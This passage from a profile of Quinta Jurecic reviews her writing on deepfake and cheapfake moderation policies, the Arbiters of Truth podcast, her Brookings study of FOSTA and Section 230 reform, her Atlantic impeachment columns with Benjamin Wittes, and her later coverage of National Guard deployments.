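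Chesney, Citron and Jurecic responded the next day in *Facebook Takes a Step Forward on Deepfakes—And Stumbles*. They were glad that Facebook was acting but thought the policy "does not go far enough", and they noted that Pelosi's staff and Joe Biden's presidential campaign were angry about it. The Pelosi video did not meet the second condition because its makers had used ordinary editing. A recent clip of Biden, cut so that he seemed to make a racist remark, appears to fall under the exemption for omitted words, so the policy apparently covered neither of the two best-known fakes of the campaign so far. Samuel Woolley, an expert on digital propaganda, similarly complained to Quartz that Facebook was tackling deepfakes, which were not yet widespread, and ignoring the much larger problem of images and videos altered with simple editing.

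Citron had advised Facebook on the policy. In comments reproduced by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, she identified another gap: the rule was about words, which deepfake sex videos often lack. The three co-authors had noted that the vast majority of deepfakes were pornography made without the subject's consent.

### Thirty-six hours in August 2020

Later that January, the House Ethics Committee warned members of Congress that posting deepfakes or other deceptive video could break the House's code of conduct. In *Members of the House Are on Notice*, Douek, Jurecic and Schulz (2020) welcomed this as a small step. They found it bizarre that people expected private companies to police how elected politicians speak to voters, and thought democratic institutions were better suited to the job. They did not expect severe punishments, since the House had expelled only five members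 in its history, three of them for fighting for the Confederacy. But they thought members might want to avoid the embarrassment of an investigation.

Seven months later a senior member tested the rule. Jurecic and Schulz (2020), in *Thirty-Six Hours of Cheapfakes*, analysed three videos of Biden that Republicans posted on 30 and 31 August:

| Posted by | The edit | What the platforms did |
|---|---|---|
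| Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican | Added "for police" to a question from the activist Ady Barkan, so that Biden seemed to agree to cut police funding | Twitter labelled it; Facebook apparently did nothing; Scalise deleted it |
| Dan Scavino, a White House official | Put Biden, snoring, into a 2011 television interview with the singer Harry Belafonte | Twitter labelled it and later removed it over a copyright complaint; Facebook marked it as false; YouTube took it down, according to its creator |
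| The Trump campaign's @TrumpWarRoom account | Cut a sentence so that Biden's summary of Trump's message sounded like his own view | Twitter labelled it and limited sharing; YouTube left it up |

Barkan had the degenerative disease ALS and spoke through a computer. His lips did not move, so viewers had no visual clue that someone had added words.

Jurecic and Schulz credited Twitter with improving, since it had done nothing about the Pelosi video, but Scavino's post had more than two million views before it came down. They concluded that no moderation policy could do much about politicians who felt no shame and faced no consequences for deceiving people. Scalise conceded on Fox that the clip should not have been edited, but he did not apologise. The Ethics Committee had said nothing by the time they published, which was a bad sign because in January they had looked to it for the kind of political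 restraint that platforms could not supply.

These articles and *Platform Justice* treat AI as a way to filter or forge content. Jurecic takes no position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk in them.

### Arbiters of Truth

On 31 October 2019 Lawfare (2019) released the first episode of "Arbiters of Truth", a podcast series about disinformation and online speech before the 2020 election. Jurecic hosted it with Evelyn Douek and Kate Klonick, who study the law of online speech, and Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia. From the start they planned to discuss both disinformation and remedies that might do more harm than the disinformation itself.

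The series continued long after the election and was weekly, according to Jurecic's CV. In a typical episode, two of the hosts interviewed an expert or a journalist for about an hour. In early 2022 Lawfare gave the series its own feed but still published episodes on the main Lawfare Podcast. The old episodes are now listed on a directory page titled *Explore every episode of the podcast Scaling Laws*, so Lawfare seems to have reused the feed for a newer programme named after a term from AI research.

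On 16 January 2020, nine days after Facebook announced its deepfake policy, Jurecic and Douek interviewed Jurecic's co-authors Chesney and Citron. They discussed the guests' 2018 paper, which presented deepfakes as a looming threat to privacy, democracy and national security, according to the summary in *Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron on Deep Fakes* (Patja, Chesney and Citron, 2020). Jurecic agreed that the threat was serious, but in her own articles she paid more attention to crude fakes. Two weeks after the interview, she, Douek and Schulz wrote that they knew of no prominent American politician who had tweeted a genuine deepfake.

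The programme also covered doubts about its own subject. Lawfare's episode *The Disinformation Industrial Complex* discusses an essay by the reporter Joe Bernstein, who thought worry about bad information attracted more attention and money than the problem deserved. Jurecic came to share some of this scepticism. In 2022 she wrote that research had not established whether fake news changes what people believe or do, and that there were real reasons to doubt how much online activity had affected the 2016 election.

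Lawfare's *Latest in Arbiters of Truth* includes episodes on recommendation algorithms, a Texas social media law and outside auditors for content moderation. In another episode, Jurecic and Douek asked two emergency physicians what state medical licensing boards could do about doctors who spread disinformation.

### What FOSTA did

In May 2021 Jurecic moved from managing editor to Brookings fellow and senior editor, which allowed her to write a much longer study of FOSTA, *The politics of Section 230 reform*. Brookings launched it at a public event in March 2022. Lawmakers had introduced more than twenty bills to change Section 230 since the start of 2021, and she thought hardly any of them took into account what had happened after FOSTA, the previous change to the law.

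FOSTA's main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site. Senate investigators had found that its staff removed words such as "teenage" and "little girl" from sex advertisements and still published the ads. But federal agents seized the site in April 2018, days before Trump signed FOSTA, and prosecutors charged its executives under older laws.

The clearest evidence of FOSTA's effects comes from companies that cited the law as their reason for acting. Two of them, Craigslist and Cloudflare, were not the kind of business that the law's supporters had said they were targeting. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote. Cloudflare, which provides technical services to websites, cut off Switter, a social network that sex workers had joined because other platforms were removing their accounts. Cloudflare's lawyer said the company was still working out how the authorities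 would apply FOSTA.

Jurecic also collected evidence about sex workers' safety, because many had used these sites to find and check clients without working on the street:

- In a 2018 online survey by the advocacy group COYOTE-RI, 60% of respondents said that FOSTA had led them to accept less safe clients. The share who screened clients fell from 92% to 63%.
- In a 2020 online survey by another group, Hacking//Hustling, 33% reported more violence against them since the law.
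- Prostitution arrests in San Antonio between March and August 2018 were 58% higher than a year earlier, which fits with more people working outdoors.
- The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp found that killings of women fell by 10% to 17% in cities where Craigslist had opened an erotic services section in the 2000s.

Advocacy groups that opposed the law ran both surveys, and people chose whether to answer. A bigger problem is that Backpage disappeared in the same month FOSTA took effect. Much of the harm may come from Backpage's seizure, which would have happened without the new law. Jurecic sets out the dates clearly but does not really separate the two causes, and her case against FOSTA would be stronger if she did.

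The same problem affects part of her evidence from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office reported in June 2021 that the FBI had become much less able to find trafficking victims after Backpage closed. Advertisers had scattered across many sites, some abroad, and Backpage had cooperated with investigators. But its figures on prosecutions are about FOSTA itself. The Justice Department had used the law's new crime of running a site to promote prostitution in only two cases, and one defendant was acquitted on that charge. Prosecutors already had effective money laundering and racketeering laws.

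Jurecic considers whether the threat of prosecution had scared traffickers away, as supporters could argue, but notes that the auditors had no data showing a decline in online trafficking. They described a trade that had split up across platforms rather than shrunk.

### Lessons for Section 230

Jurecic argued that Congress was silent about FOSTA because the law's effects suited neither party. Republicans mostly complained that platforms removed too much, but under FOSTA, reducing platforms' immunity had made them remove more. Democrats mostly wanted more removed, and FOSTA had shown who gets hurt when companies do that carelessly. She compared Section 230 to a sensitive dial because small adjustments to it can have large and unexpected effects.

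She applied this to the bills then before Congress. A proposal from two Democratic senators would have removed platforms' immunity for "health misinformation" that algorithms promoted during a public health emergency, and let the health secretary decide what counted. Jurecic warned that a later administration could use that power against information about abortion or health care for transgender people. She preferred the bipartisan PACT Act, under which a platform would lose immunity for material a judge had found illegal if it did not remove the material within four days of receiving the court order. That largely avoids the objection to "reasonable steps", because the platform does not have to guess what the law requires. She was also interested in proposals to investigate first, through a commission or by making companies share data with researchers.

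A note on the paper discloses that Facebook and Google give money to Brookings, and advice to go slowly suits companies that benefit from Section 230. But Jurecic argued that Facebook's support for FOSTA should have reassured nobody, because a company of its size can afford moderators and lawyers that a small site cannot.

In 2018, Jurecic and Citron objected that FOSTA dealt with one problem at a time, and favoured a broader rewrite of Section 230. But by 2022 Jurecic was praising a narrow bill for its caution. Seven years after FOSTA passed, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had campaigned for it, agreed that the law had not achieved its purpose, but concluded that narrow reforms were not enough.

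## Contributing writer and then staff writer at The Atlantic, from 2018

While she was an editor at Lawfare, Jurecic also wrote for The Atlantic, which has a much wider audience. Her CV lists May 2018 as her start as a contributing writer, a regular outside author who is not on the staff, but the magazine had already published three of her articles by then. The first was "Is America on the Verge of a Constitutional Crisis?", which she wrote with Wittes and which was published on 17 March.

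Several of her early articles returned to subjects from her other work. "A Choice Between Cruelty and Mercy", from June 2018, is about the Trump administration's border policies. Its web address includes the word "antigone", so she seems to have gone back to *Antigone*, the play she had once used to criticise Obama. She wrote about sextortion in February 2019. That October she wrote about Katie Hill, a congresswoman who resigned after news sites published intimate photographs of her. In May 2021 she wrote about Facebook's ban on Trump. Her CV, which stops that month, lists no Atlantic articles with AI in the title.

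She also argued for impeachment in the magazine after the Mueller report came out. In June 2019 she wrote "Kamala Harris's Mistake". The mistake, according to the article's web address, was endorsing Trump's prosecution. Jurecic wanted Congress to judge the president, but apparently did not want someone running against him to call for criminal charges.

The New York Times published 16 of her opinion pieces in 2018 and 2019. Ten of them appeared one per weekday, from 13 to 17 August 2018 and from 26 to 30 August 2019. Most were about Trump, the FBI or the Russia investigation; one exception was "Who Owns the Amazon?"

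### The weekly impeachment column

Trump's first impeachment grew out of a July 2019 phone call with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. The White House released a summary of the call on 25 September. At a panel that day, Jurecic answered "Yes" when a moderator asked whether Trump's conduct, on the facts then known, met the framers' understanding of an impeachable offence (National Constitution Center transcript, 2019).

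A month later, she and Wittes began a weekly Atlantic feature on the impeachment and its aftermath, while she was still teaching at Georgetown. In her CV, she dates the feature "from November 2019 through August 2019", which must be a slip for August 2020. She lists 36 joint columns between 29 October 2019 and 4 August 2020, about half of her Atlantic articles up to May 2021.

On 9 December 2019, Jurecic and Wittes published "If the Witnesses Could Exonerate Trump, Why Aren't They Testifying?", which Government Executive also ran as a *Viewpoint* (2019). The column answered Matt Gaetz, a Republican congressman who had said on television that Trump would benefit if senior aides testified, because they could clear him. Jurecic and Wittes replied that only someone fairly sure the aides would not testify could say this.

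They started with three facts they considered beyond dispute. Trump had asked Zelensky to announce investigations into the Biden family and into a conspiracy theory about the 2016 election. He had frozen military aid to Ukraine. His administration had told the Ukrainians that the aid depended on the announcement.

Trump's defence therefore came down to his intent. He might have been sincerely worried about corruption, or he might have wanted to harm a political opponent. And he might have ordered the link between the aid and the investigations himself, or his subordinates might have made it without him. Jurecic and Wittes named five men who could speak to these questions:

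| Witness | What he was in a position to know | His dealings with the House by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer | Trump had told officials working on Ukraine to "talk to Rudy" | Had not appeared, though Trump said he wanted to |
| Mike Pompeo, secretary of state | Listened to the call and met Trump about the aid | Produced no documents; the House had not subpoenaed his testimony |
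| Mick Mulvaney, acting chief of staff | Seems to have helped place the hold on the aid at Trump's request | Defied a subpoena |
| John Bolton, former national security adviser | Met Trump alone about the aid | Would not comply without a court order; the House withdrew its demand |
| Charles Kupperman, Bolton's deputy | Was acting national security adviser when the White House released the aid | Asked a court whether he had to testify; the House withdrew its demand |

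Mulvaney had already told a press conference that the White House held up the aid partly because it wanted investigations. Bolton had publicly suggested that the White House was afraid of what he might say.

The column's inference from silence is stronger for some of the five than for others. A president can want to keep advisers' conversations private even when they would help him, which is why Gaetz mentioned executive privilege. The House was also partly responsible for the gaps in the evidence. Turley (2020), in *The Bolton Factor*, complained that it had refused to subpoena Bolton although he had been "signaling to the point of screaming" that he was eager to testify. This is a fair criticism of the House's tactics, but it does little to weaken Jurecic and Wittes's argument, since they expected Bolton's evidence to hurt Trump.

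They were probably right about Bolton. In early January 2020 he said he would testify at the Senate trial if senators subpoenaed him. Later that month, the New York Times reported on the manuscript of his book. According to *John Bolton Bombshell Roils Impeachment Trial* (Johnson, 2020), Bolton wrote in the manuscript that Trump had told him directly that he wanted to keep the aid frozen until Ukraine helped with the investigations. Trump denied it.

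Bolton's account addressed the question of who had linked the aid to the investigations, which was central to the defence by Trump's lawyers. One of them, Mike Purpura, had told the Senate that "not a single witness testified" that Trump himself had mentioned a connection. As HeraldNet's *Bolton’s the witness Trump’s lawyers deny exists* points out, the important words were "witness" and "testified", since the claim was true only because Bolton had not testified.

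Democratic senators later asked the defence a version of the column's question. The lawyers would not name anyone they could call to clear the president, according to The Week's *Trump's lawyers won't name any witnesses they could call to clear Trump*. Still, Bolton made his claim in a book and never under oath, and his account cannot establish what the other four would have said.

### The Senate trial and its aftermath

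On 13 January 2020, Jurecic and Wittes published a column titled "The Senate Trial Will Be Totally Predictable—With One Potential for Surprise". Witness testimony was the obvious candidate for the surprise, since Bolton had offered to testify a week earlier.

On 31 January the Senate considered whether to allow any motion to subpoena witnesses or documents. The Congressional Record shows that the rules gave the two sides up to four hours of argument, split equally. Senators voted 51 to 49 against allowing such motions. The Bulwark attributes the result to a pressure campaign led by Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader.

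In *The Incomprehensibly Weak Case for Acquittal Without Witnesses*, Wittes (2020) compared a trial without witnesses to a scene in the film *The Player* in which a studio executive suggests saving money by doing without screenwriters. Two days later, the Senate acquitted Trump on both charges. Mitt Romney was the only Republican who voted to convict, and he did so on one charge.

On the day of the acquittal, Jurecic and Wittes published "23 Dangerous Propositions the Senate Just Ratified". The title treats the vote as a precedent, with some justification, because a later president's lawyers can cite it. But "ratified" is too strong, because senators can vote to acquit without agreeing that a president may do whatever Trump's lawyers said he could. Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, voted against witnesses because he thought the House had already proved its main allegations. He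 called Trump's conduct inappropriate, but thought it did not justify removal and that voters should decide.

The Senate tried Trump again in February 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. The New Republic noted that seven Republicans voted to convict him this time, and that conviction required ten more. So the first acquittal had not committed every Republican to tolerating Trump's conduct, but the Senate still acquitted him again.

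Bolton later blamed both failures on partisanship, and mostly on the Democrats. The Bulwark replied that he was the sort of senior Republican House Democrats had hoped would make the Ukraine case less partisan. Jurecic had been wary of relying on such people. In November 2019, as the diplomats William Taylor and George Kent testified to the House, she wrote "Stop Waiting for a Savior", whose web address includes the words "aren't going to save us", referring to the two men. Bolton's disclosure damaged Trump's defence but did not change the verdict.

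Two-thirds of the joint columns came after the acquittal. In "The Oversight Wars Are Not Going Away", from 11 February 2020, Jurecic and Wittes looked ahead to the other disputes between Trump and the House. Government Executive summarised their forecast as skirmishes that would "come to a head over the next few months". They were half right, because the Supreme Court ruled in July on the House's demand for Trump's financial records but sent the case back to the lower courts. Jurecic responded to the decision with "Mazars Is a Victory for Rule of Law", and in March 2021 she co-wrote a Lawfare article about where the financial records cases were going.

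In April 2020 they also published "Being an Actual Authoritarian Is Too Much Work for Trump", and in June "Yet Another Week of Trump Failing to be an Actual Authoritarian". Those titles are hard to reconcile with Trump's attempt to overturn the election that winter. The last column in the series, 2020's "Trump is Terrified of Losing", has held up much better. Jurecic seems to have adjusted her view, because in February 2021 she wrote about "The Evolution of Trump's Threat to America".

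### Staff writer

In June 2025 Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, announced that the magazine had hired Jurecic, Toluse Olorunnipa and Nancy Youssef as staff writers. Ground News' *The Atlantic Announces Staff Writers Quinta Jurecic, Toluse Olorunnipa, and Nancy Youssef* reproduces part of the announcement, which describes "a major expansion" of the editorial staff. Jurecic came from Brookings and Lawfare, Olorunnipa from the Washington Post, where he had been a national political reporter, and Youssef from the Wall Street Journal, where she had been a national security correspondent.

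*'The Atlantic' Hires 4 New Editorial Staffers*, in the trade publication MediaPost, names all three among 14 recent staff-writer hires. Lawfare puts Jurecic's current biography under her old posts, and in June 2026 the one under *Document* (Jurecic, 2019), a short post about Paul Manafort's sentencing, still listed her as a staff writer at The Atlantic.

In October 2025 she wrote for the magazine about Trump's deployments of the National Guard to American cities. Governors normally command the Guard. UConn's *The National Guard* (2026) explains that the Constitution makes the president its commander when the federal government calls it into national service. Washington, D.C., has no governor, so its Guard always answers to the president. Trump mobilised 800 Guard troops there in August 2025, officially to support local police.

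Jurecic had written about federal force in cities during Trump's first term. In June 2020, after the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, she published "Trump is Exploiting D.C.'s Lack of Statehood". A month later, as federal officers confronted protesters in Portland, she and Wittes wrote "Nothing Can Justify the Attack on Portland". D.C.'s lack of statehood was still a legal weakness five years later.

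Outside Washington, a president who wants to use the Guard against a governor's wishes has to take control of it under federal law. Human Rights First, an advocacy group that opposed Trump's deployments, accepts that presidents have done this before, but describes those cases as rare and serious. It cites Dwight Eisenhower, who took control of the Arkansas National Guard in 1957 to enforce a court order on school desegregation in Little Rock that the governor had resisted. That precedent makes it hard to argue that a president may never override a governor, so the remaining question is what grounds justify doing so.

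Tom Nichols, another Atlantic writer, had focused on Trump's motives for sending 2,000 Guard members to Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. In *Trump Is Using the National Guard as Bait*, Nichols (2025) argued that Trump wanted to distract from his failures and assert control over the military. He warned that the troops' presence could provoke violence, which Trump might then use to justify harsher measures, and urged the public to show restraint. That is sensible advice for protesters, but it depends on a reading of Trump's intentions that is difficult to prove. The legal question is easier to test, because a court can decide whether the conditions for taking over a state's Guard are met without determining what the president hopes will happen.
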